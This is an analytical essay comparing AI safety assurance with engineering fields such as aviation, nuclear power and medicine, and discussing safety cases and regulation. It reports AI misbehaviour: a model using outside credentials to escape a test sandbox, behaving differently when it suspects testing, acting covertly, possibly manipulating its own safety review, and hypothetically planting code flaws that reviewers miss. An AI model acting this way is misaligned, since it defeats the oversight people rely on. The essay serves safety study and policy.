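The Wright brothers measured the lift of some 200 small wings in a home-made wind tunnel before they flew in 1903, so they weren't guessing, even though aircraft are the usual example of engineering without theory. By the time airlines carried many passengers, engineers could calculate lift well. The Comet, the first jet airliner, had a structural problem instead. Two of them broke up over the Mediterranean in January and April 1954, killing 56 people. Each flight had stretched the pressurised cabin slightly, and cracks had grown near the corners of openings, where stress concentrates.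 BYU Design Review attributes the rounded windows of modern airliners to these crashes.

The manufacturer, de Havilland, had tested for fatigue. A section of cabin lasted more than 15,000 pressurisations, while the two aircraft failed after roughly 1,300 and 900 flights. The test section lasted so long because engineers had first used it for a strength test at up to twice the normal pressure, which stretched the metal around the openings and made it more resistant to fatigue than the same metal in the aircraft.

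After the first crash, engineers made dozens of modifications to address the causes they suspected, and the Comet returned to service. The second crash came about two weeks later. Investigators found the real cause only when they put a whole Comet in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure until the cabin split.

Since 1978, US rules have required aircraft designers to assume that cracks exist and to show that inspectors will find them in time. If a crack takes 20,000 flights to grow from detectable to dangerous, inspecting every 10,000 flights gives two chances to find it. If each inspection catches 90% of cracks, and the misses are independent, two inspections will catch 99%. This is probably the best approach to copy for people who expect AI audits to miss things. But it depends on knowing how fast a crack grows, and a hidden flaw in an AI model might have no effect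 until it causes harm.

### The reactor, where theory came first

In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor, Chicago Pile-1, under the stands of a university stadium in the middle of the city. It had no containment building, and high-school dropouts waiting to be drafted had stacked the bricks. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the pile was safe because Fermi understood it.

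When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split others. If each split causes k more on average, the reaction grows by a factor of kⁿ over n rounds. It dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi went up to k = 1.0006, at which doubling takes

ln 2 / 0.0006 ≈ 1,150 rounds

The reaction in the pile doubled every two minutes, so an average round took about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons cause the next split far sooner than that, but about 0.65% of them emerge late, and those few slow the reaction enough for people to control it. If k exceeds about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and it speeds up too fast for anyone to stop. Fermi knew about this limit in advance and raised k less than a tenth of the way from 1 to that limit. He let the reaction keep doubling for 28 minutes, to about 16,000 times its starting level, and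 then shut it down.

Inspectors would not have helped people who didn't know about delayed neutrons. Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that Fermi could have been wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb exploded with three times the expected force because its designers had thought the lithium-7 in it would be inert.

Pumps, valves and people could also cause accidents at nuclear power stations, so engineers needed more than physics to assess the danger. They developed probabilistic risk assessment, which traces how an accident could unfold and multiplies the probabilities of each step. If a pipe leaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 100, both should happen together once in 100,000 years. A large 1975 study for the US government used this method to estimate that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

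Four years later, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Leveson says that the plant's computer was printing alarms hours late when the operators had minutes to decide. The 1975 study had identified small leaks and human error as important, so its method had identified the right kind of accident, though not this specific one.

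Fukushima exposed a worse weakness, which is that a single event can disable both a system and its backup. In 2011 an earthquake cut the plant's outside power, and the tsunami it caused flooded most of the backup generators. Multiplying the chances of those two failures as if they were independent would have made losing both seem very unlikely. By then, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 years in total, and five cores had melted at three plants, or one per 2,900 years of operation. That is about seven times the rate estimated in 1975. The comparison is rough because the 1975 estimate covered only two American designs, but that alone can hardly explain so large a difference.

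Nanda's layered defences for AI depend on the same multiplication. Leveson adds that engineers have to design for independence, for example by combining electronic and hydraulic parts, which fail in different ways.

### Medicines that nobody can explain

Medicine offers the most hope that safety can be checked without understanding. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, and nobody knew how it worked until 1971. Researchers can test a drug in a controlled trial without knowing how it works. They give the drug to half of a group of patients, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. If the difference is too large to be due to chance, the drug caused it.

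Governments made such evidence compulsory only after disasters. In 1937 an American company sold an antibiotic dissolved in a poisonous liquid without testing the mixture for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year by requiring evidence of safety before sale. Around 1960 thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly in Europe. In 1962 Congress added a requirement for controlled studies showing that a drug works. Researchers did not identify the main protein that thalidomide acts on until 2010, when doctors were already using the drug again, under strict controls, for leprosy and cancer.

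Drug trials, like tests of AI, can easily miss a rare harm. Drug developers therefore start with a few volunteers and move to larger groups, and regulators keep collecting reports of harm after approval. An AI developer could copy this approach fairly directly by releasing a system in stages.

The comparison is also weaker because, as Nguyen observes, AI developers train systems directly against the measures they use to judge them, while practical and ethical constraints stop medical researchers from using their evaluations to improve a treatment repeatedly. A drug also can't learn to do well in its trial. The molecule sold in ten years will be the same one that was tested, so six or seven years of trials are worth the wait, but many AI models would be obsolete before such a trial had enrolled its second group.

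### Programs small enough to prove

Leveson's main example of unsafe software is the Therac-25, a machine for treating cancer with radiation. Similar machines had hardware that prevented an overdose. The Therac-25's designers left it out because they trusted the software to do the same job. Between 1985 and 1987 the machine gave several patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, before the manufacturer added hardware protection.

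She prefers to remove a hazard where possible instead of guarding against it. Someone worried about fire can install sprinklers, which help only if they work, or build with materials that don't burn. Removing the hazard may mean giving up some of the benefits. Among AI safety proposals, monitors are like sprinklers, and a system without access to anything dangerous is closer to a building that can't burn.

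Leveson also advises keeping designs simple enough to check. A Canadian utility, Ontario Hydro, wrote about 6,000 lines of very plain code to shut down a nuclear reactor, kept hardware backups, and verified the program. The equivalent system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines and several hundred microprocessors, and it mixed control of the reactor with emergency shutdown. Leveson thought it was beyond the verification methods of the time.

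The seL4 kernel took simplicity much further. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can access. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what their specification requires. The whole project took about 20 person-years, and the proof revealed more than 100 bugs that testing had missed. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked as described, so the proof didn't rule out attacks that exploit processor timing.

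AI could now do most of that proof-writing in days. But the researchers had designed seL4 so that they could prove things about it, and they knew precisely what a kernel should do, while developers of language models have neither advantage. A verified kernel could help to contain a model, as the gate contained the insulin pump's network, but it wouldn't stop the model from misusing its legitimate access.

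Almost all other software still relies on testing and frequent repair, including most software that people would call safe.

### Who uses which comparison

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, compares the present ignorance about AI to the early history of steam engines. For a long time people knew only that the engines worked, until scientific inquiry produced thermodynamics. He sees mechanistic interpretability as a similar inquiry, although he has also doubted that anyone will ever explain neural networks perfectly.

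Simon and colleagues add that thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines, and that aerodynamics helped to explain how birds fly. These are good reasons to want a theory of deep learning but poor evidence that it will arrive in time, because steamboats kept exploding during the decades it took to develop thermodynamics.

Some researchers use the steam engine simply as a measure of difficulty. Chris Olah drew up a scale on which making AI safe might be as hard as building a steam engine, as hard as the Apollo moon programme, or harder. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic puts the problem at the level of the steam engine if developers only have to remove faults they can detect, and argues that nobody has ruled out the Apollo level. *How hard a problem is alignment* puts Apollo's cost at about $200 billion in today's money, which AI companies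 and governments could afford. Boilers were still killing hundreds of Americans a year in 1905, so the steam engine seems an odd choice for the easy end of the scale.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to compare AI to technologies that give engineers only one chance. A space probe has to work in conditions that its builders can only approximate on Earth, and nobody can repair it after launch. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, which seems to have crashed because its designers hadn't anticipated everything it would meet. He also points out the difference that matters most to Yudkowsky and Soares, which is that a space agency can buy another probe, but nobody could try again to control a superintelligence that had killed everyone.

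They call this the gap between before and after. Engineers can test their ideas only on AI systems too weak to overpower them, but the ideas must then work the first time on one that could. The reactor is a second warning, because a useful reaction is only slightly weaker than a disastrous one. Fermi knew where the limit between the two was, but nobody knows where the equivalent limit is for AI.

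In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Soares also compares AI with computer security. An attacker looks for the weakest line in a program, whereas wind and gravity don't target the weakest rivet in a bridge. A safety margin that is ample against chance may be worthless against a capable system that searches for ways around it.

### What carries over to neural networks

The optimists are right that a network is much easier to study than a boiler. Nineteenth-century engineers couldn't see inside a boiler under pressure, and an explosion destroyed much of the evidence. Ball says researchers have "perfect information" about what happens inside a network. They can also copy a network, damage the copy and run it again. The Franklin Institute's boiler experiments took six years, while an AI researcher can try hundreds of changes in an afternoon.

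Researchers can cause failures on purpose, as they do for auditing games. Hubinger calls models with planted flaws a "testing ground for iteration", according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*. This is an advantage over fields that had to wait for accidents. But planted flaws may be as unrepresentative of flaws that arise on their own as the Comet's test section was of the aircraft in service.

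Medicines and boilers also show that a field can become much safer without a complete theory. But each relied on something staying the same long enough for experience to build up. *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions* (Marten, 1872), published for an inspection and insurance company, briefly described past explosions, and it was useful because each year's boilers resembled the previous year's. The US boiler code arrived 115 years after Watt's patent expired. AI developers replace their best models every few months, and an incident report about one model is only a rough guide to its successor.

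The history of steam boilers gives some support to the idea of a gap between before and after. Decades of fairly safe use at low pressure gave engineers little warning of how the same designs would behave at high pressure, which strained the boilers and exposed weaknesses in their materials. They were able to learn what was wrong from the explosions because an explosion killed dozens or hundreds of people and left everyone else alive to investigate.

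How much this counts against AI depends on whether its failures will grow gradually. If early systems cause damage that people survive, developers can learn from those accidents, as they already can from models that attacked real computer systems. Developers could also try to make the first dangerous system's failure survivable by detecting the problem and switching the system off. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the switch then has to work the first time. Adler thinks it should be possible to add some robustness in such ways, but he wouldn't want to bet on it when the stakes are so high.

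The remaining difference is that a boiler works the same way whether or not it is being inspected. A few engineered products have performed better under inspection than in normal use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions until the test was over. The cars had passed official tests for years, but on the road some of them emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The deception came to light because researchers had fitted ordinary cars with measuring equipment and driven them on public roads.

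Regulators could do something similar for AI by monitoring models in real use. Finding out afterwards was acceptable with exhaust fumes, though, because the harm built up slowly. Volkswagen's software also followed fixed rules that its programmers had written, so investigators could find the code and read it. Evaluation awareness in a language model, by contrast, comes from training, and nobody can yet identify all the places where it affects behaviour.

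Leveson also thought that making a dangerous technology safer was more practical than campaigning against it. Watt campaigned against high-pressure steam and Thomas Edison later campaigned against high-voltage electricity, but they only delayed the adoption of these technologies. Another inventor, Elihu Thomson, agreed that high voltage was dangerous, but he designed safety devices for it and argued that the companies with the best devices would win customers. Leveson was writing about technologies whose accidents left survivors, so her view doesn't settle whether superintelligence should be banned. Thomson's approach also works only if customers can tell a safe product from a dangerous one. A factory owner could see whether an electrical installation had a safety device, but a company choosing between two AI models can't see which one has a hidden flaw.

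## What a checkable safety claim contains, and whether deployment would wait for it

A buyer who can't see a system's flaws can ask the seller for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough for a given use. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the early 1990s, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The operator writes the argument, and the regulator looks for weaknesses in it.

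The case starts with a top claim that states which system has which property, under what conditions and with what confidence. An argument then breaks this claim into sub-claims that together imply it, and evidence such as test results supports each one. Engineers also record defeaters, which are reasons why part of the argument might fail, and they must either answer each one or leave it on the record as open.

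### A safety case for a coding agent

Suppose the maker of the insulin pump wants an AI agent to write code for the phone app that shows patients their blood sugar. The agent has no internet access, and a person reviews each change. The top claim might be, with 95% confidence, that over the next three months this version of the agent will knowingly insert an exploitable security flaw in fewer than one in 10,000 changes.

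"Knowingly" is the hardest word to check, because a deliberate security flaw can look exactly like a mistake. But the claim may well be true only with that word in it, since models, like human programmers, insert flaws by mistake. If the word were removed, testers could check the claim by counting flaws, but it would almost certainly be false.

| Sub-claim | Possible evidence | Can present methods support it? |
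|---|---|---|
| The company uses the same agent that it tested | Records of the weights, instructions and permissions | Yes |
| On tasks like the tests, the agent almost never inserts a flaw that looks deliberate | Test changes that security experts inspect | Yes |
| Reviewers catch most deliberate flaws before release | Flaws planted among ordinary changes | Partly |
| The agent behaves the same when it doesn't suspect a test | Measuring and altering its activations | Partly |
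| No rare trigger, such as a date or a customer's name, makes it sabotage the app | Audits of its activations and training data | Hardly |
| The flaws that look like mistakes are mistakes | An explanation of the computation behind them | No |

Testing can provide much of the evidence. By the rule of three, 30,000 test changes without a suspicious flaw would support a rate below one in 10,000. If the experts recognise only 60% of deliberate flaws, the same claim would need 50,000 changes. The company could measure the reviewers' detection rate by planting 300 flaws. If they catch 270, their true rate is probably between 87% and 93%. But an agent deliberately doing harm would choose flaws that reviewers tend to miss, so people trying to get flaws past the reviewers should design the planted ones.

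Testers can learn a little about what the agent knew by later showing it the flawed code as someone else's work. If it immediately points out the flaw, it had the knowledge to avoid it. That doesn't show the flaw was deliberate, since people also miss errors in their own work that they would notice in a colleague's. If it doesn't point out the flaw, it may still have known, because a deceptive agent could pretend not to see it.

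The sub-claim about whether the agent suspects it is being tested has to be supported by evidence from its internals. It would be somewhat reassuring if flaws became no more common when researchers suppressed the agent's awareness of being tested. Audits offer less reassurance about flaws with a rare trigger, because nobody knows how often they detect flaws that arise naturally.

If d₁, d₂ and so on are the chances that each sub-claim is false, the chance that all of them hold is at least

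1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₆)

whether or not the doubts are independent. It is also never higher than the chance that the weakest one holds. If five sub-claims each carry a doubt of 1% and the one about triggers carries 20%, the whole argument deserves between 75% and 80% confidence. Another million tests on ordinary tasks would hardly change that.

The company would do better to make the app's safety depend less on the weak sub-claims. It could build the app to display readings but never send commands to the pump. A deliberate flaw might then expose a patient's data but couldn't make the pump deliver insulin. The case for this design would be a control argument, which is meant to show that the system is safe even if the model is trying to cause harm, whereas an inability argument is meant to show that the model isn't capable of the harm.

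### A trial at an invented robot company

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) spent 12 weeks on a similar case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They invented a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5, and damage from faulty code must stay below $10 million.

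They hoped to reuse an inability argument that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. Phuong's team tested how well models could act stealthily and understand their own situation, two abilities a model would need for scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. The team argued that the models were too weak at both to cause severe harm inside Google.

RobotCorp couldn't rely on this argument because it assumed Google's own oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. The argument also gave no figure for "severe harm", which reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. The human results that Google DeepMind used for comparison were noisy, and on two of five tasks the comparison gave the opposite result.

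Barrett and colleagues therefore limited the agent to product code, added monitoring, and planned changes that would help the robots withstand bad code. Even so, 18 defeaters remained. For example, the agent might act faster than anyone could respond, and nobody had derived the case's target of one in 10,000. In the end they changed RobotCorp's decision to only whether to pay for more controls and evidence, leaving it to consider deployment later.

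Every company that builds on a general-purpose model faces the same safety work. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to supply a safety case with each model and state the conditions under which the case holds, as makers of railway and car components do for their products. They know of no AI developer that does this.

### Whether the person who signs understands it

A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. AI can now write a coherent case that nobody understands, and developers are in a hurry. Barrett and colleagues therefore propose that whoever approves a deployment should also make a checkable claim about their own understanding.

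This person would have to understand the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and why they face this decision rather than another. Someone would test whether they can explain each of these, reason about it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. At the pump company, the chief executive might have to predict how the argument would change if the agent gained internet access, or find the mistake in a plausible argument written by an AI system.

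The executive would also list what they don't understand and note whether the decision depends on it. They may not need to know how a probe works if they know its error rate. But if they don't know whether that error rate applies to the new version of the agent, they would have a reason to wait. The executive could defer to an expert if they could say why the expert deserves their trust. Barrett and colleagues leave open how to justify a long chain of deference, in which a chief executive relies on a technology chief who relies on engineers.

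Safety cases also contain useful simplifications, and the executive should know where these stop being accurate enough to rely on. For example, treating an AI agent like a dishonest employee lets developers draw on decades of experience with insider threats, but the agent writes code faster than any employee.

There is little evidence that this would help. Barrett and colleagues designed the tests of understanding but haven't yet tried them, so nobody knows whether people who pass make better decisions. The most encouraging sign is that team members had to admit, when writing the statements, that they didn't fully understand a case they had built themselves. Understanding a safety case is also much easier than understanding a neural network. The pump company's executive could pass every test even if nobody understood how the agent works, but would at least know that nobody can yet rule out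 a hidden trigger.

### What outsiders would need

Outsiders can check the pump company's claim only if they can repeat the work behind it. They need a definition of "exploitable" that two testers would apply the same way, perhaps that a hired attacker can read or alter a patient's data within a week. They also need the exact version of the agent, with its instructions and tools. Talking to the agent isn't enough to check the sub-claims about its internals, as the audit of Anthropic's model with a hidden objective showed.

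The methods need known error rates, which the planted flaws help measure. Finally, someone independent has to choose some of the tests and be free to publish the results. For example, an agent that inserts a flaw in one change in 10,000 has about a 5% chance of inserting none in 30,000 changes. If its developer runs 20 such series and publishes only the best, there is about a 64% chance that the published series will contain no flaws.

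Access is improving, mostly because companies have agreed to it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the heads of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September 2026 that includes internal and external safety auditors. The White House has since told frontier developers to hire external auditors by 31 December. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are supposed to have nearly the same access as employees. In a letter to Senate leaders, the campaign group ARI (2026) and its allies objected that such transparency extends only as far as the companies allow. METR's review of Anthropic supports their objection, since the company removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

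### Anthropic's rating of Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour by Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. Its argument is probably the closest that current practice comes to a published safety case. One of the eight claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* concerns unknown flaws. Others are that its models probably lack strong covert abilities and that their known faults should do little harm. The report also lists ways the argument could be wrong, such as the possibility that a model's abilities change suddenly with scale.

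The argument depends especially heavily on the claim that the model has no severe, widespread flaw that nobody knows about, because Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such a flaw existed. This claim is a broader version of the sub-claim about hidden triggers, which present methods can hardly support.

Anthropic had some good new evidence on the safety of Mythos 5.2. It ran the model through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), where most tasks could be solved only by escaping. According to Help Net Security, the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. AISI, METR and Frontier Design also tested the model before release.

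But Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, and expects the problem to grow. The improvement in the sandbox could reflect better training, more suspicion or both. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* also quotes Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5.2 was better at acting covertly than earlier models in several tests, especially when overseers couldn't see its reasoning. Anthropic believes the model's scores were still low enough to support a safety argument that relies on catching harmful actions.

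So one of the eight claims became weaker, while the rating remained "low". The rating may be correct, because the sandbox results improved so much. But it is a judgement about all the evidence, so an outsider who disagrees cannot check it by repeating a single result. The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's own review of the assessment. This review might reveal mistakes, but Barrett and colleagues warn that a system that helps assess its own safety could manipulate the assessment.

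### Who could make a developer wait

Anthropic mostly decides for itself whether a low risk is low enough, and it has sometimes chosen to wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Anthropic also waits 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work.

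A company that waits alone may lose its place while its rivals release similar models anyway, but none would lose its place if they all waited. Senator Adam Schiff calls this a collective action problem in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. Even a short wait could matter, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the head of a company that is winning the race, and preparing to go public, decide how fast the race should go.

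The US government has already made companies wait, though no law ties release to evidence. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and released it widely only after the administration agreed in July 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. The administration also forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models. A June executive order asks companies to voluntarily submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. In August, five Democratic senators called the government's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable", as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports. The administration had not published its testing framework, and these episodes don't show that deployment waits for evidence others can check.

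*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills now before Congress, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, ties release most closely to permission, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal as well as public deployment, early enough to catch a model that might sabotage its developer's research.

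None of the three is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow 32-fold in that time. However, the bill would let the government issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

How well approval works also depends on the agency that carries it out. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out a weakness in another proposed framework, which required the government's testing centre to evaluate models before release but didn't let it block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed centre would then have little effect, however strict its tests were. If models instead had to wait until the centre finished, understaffing would delay safe models too.

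State laws mostly require disclosure. A California law in force since January 2026 makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents (Tam, *United States*). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Developers don't need approval before releasing a model, though since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make them restrict or withdraw one. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing code, perhaps partly because it's unclear which incidents the reporting requirement covers.

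A statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 sets a much stricter condition. Its signatories, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want a ban on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably. The statement doesn't define consensus or describe the evidence that should produce it. Safety cases that independent researchers can recheck are one plausible way to reach that consensus. According to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban, which no safety case could lift.

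### The case against demanding a proof nobody has

In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for potential harm. The AI researcher Andrew Ng objected that developers couldn't know what the bill required of them. Myrow reports in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI* that Ng predicted the bill would lead to spending on lawyers without making AI safer. The governor vetoed the bill. Ng's objection would apply more strongly to a law that required proof of safety today, because nobody can supply that proof. Developers might respond with long documents that look like proofs, and regulators in a hurry might accept them.

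Such a law would also block useful systems whose failures people could survive. The senators who complained about the government's secret process warned of another drawback, that customers who can't rely on American models may switch to Chinese ones.

These are good reasons not to demand the same evidence for everything. A regulator could instead require more evidence as the possible harm increases. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $10 million has an expected cost of $1,000. For a loss of $1 billion to have the same expected cost, its chance would have to be one in a million, and the number of tests needed without a failure would rise from 30,000 to 3 million. A coding agent with limited access could meet a standard like this even if no one fully understood how the agent works.

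The approach stops working when the possible loss is human extinction, because no feasible number of tests would be enough. The dispute is then about what to do while the evidence is missing. Amodei believes that AI can be built safely and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, so under his rule development continues until someone makes a convincing case that it is dangerous. The October statement would forbid development until it is convincingly shown to be safe. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), Amodei does want legal limits on speed, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help build its successor. A fixed wait has the advantage that developers can comply without proving anything, but it ends on schedule regardless of what researchers have learned.

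Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei has to assume that careful work can make the risks very small, and complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Critics who object that the October statement's condition amounts to a ban for now would not persuade its signatories, who asked for a ban. They would have to show that the benefits of going ahead are worth the risk, or that a ban would only let someone less careful build superintelligence first. Amodei makes both arguments, and a safety case for a particular model can't settle either.
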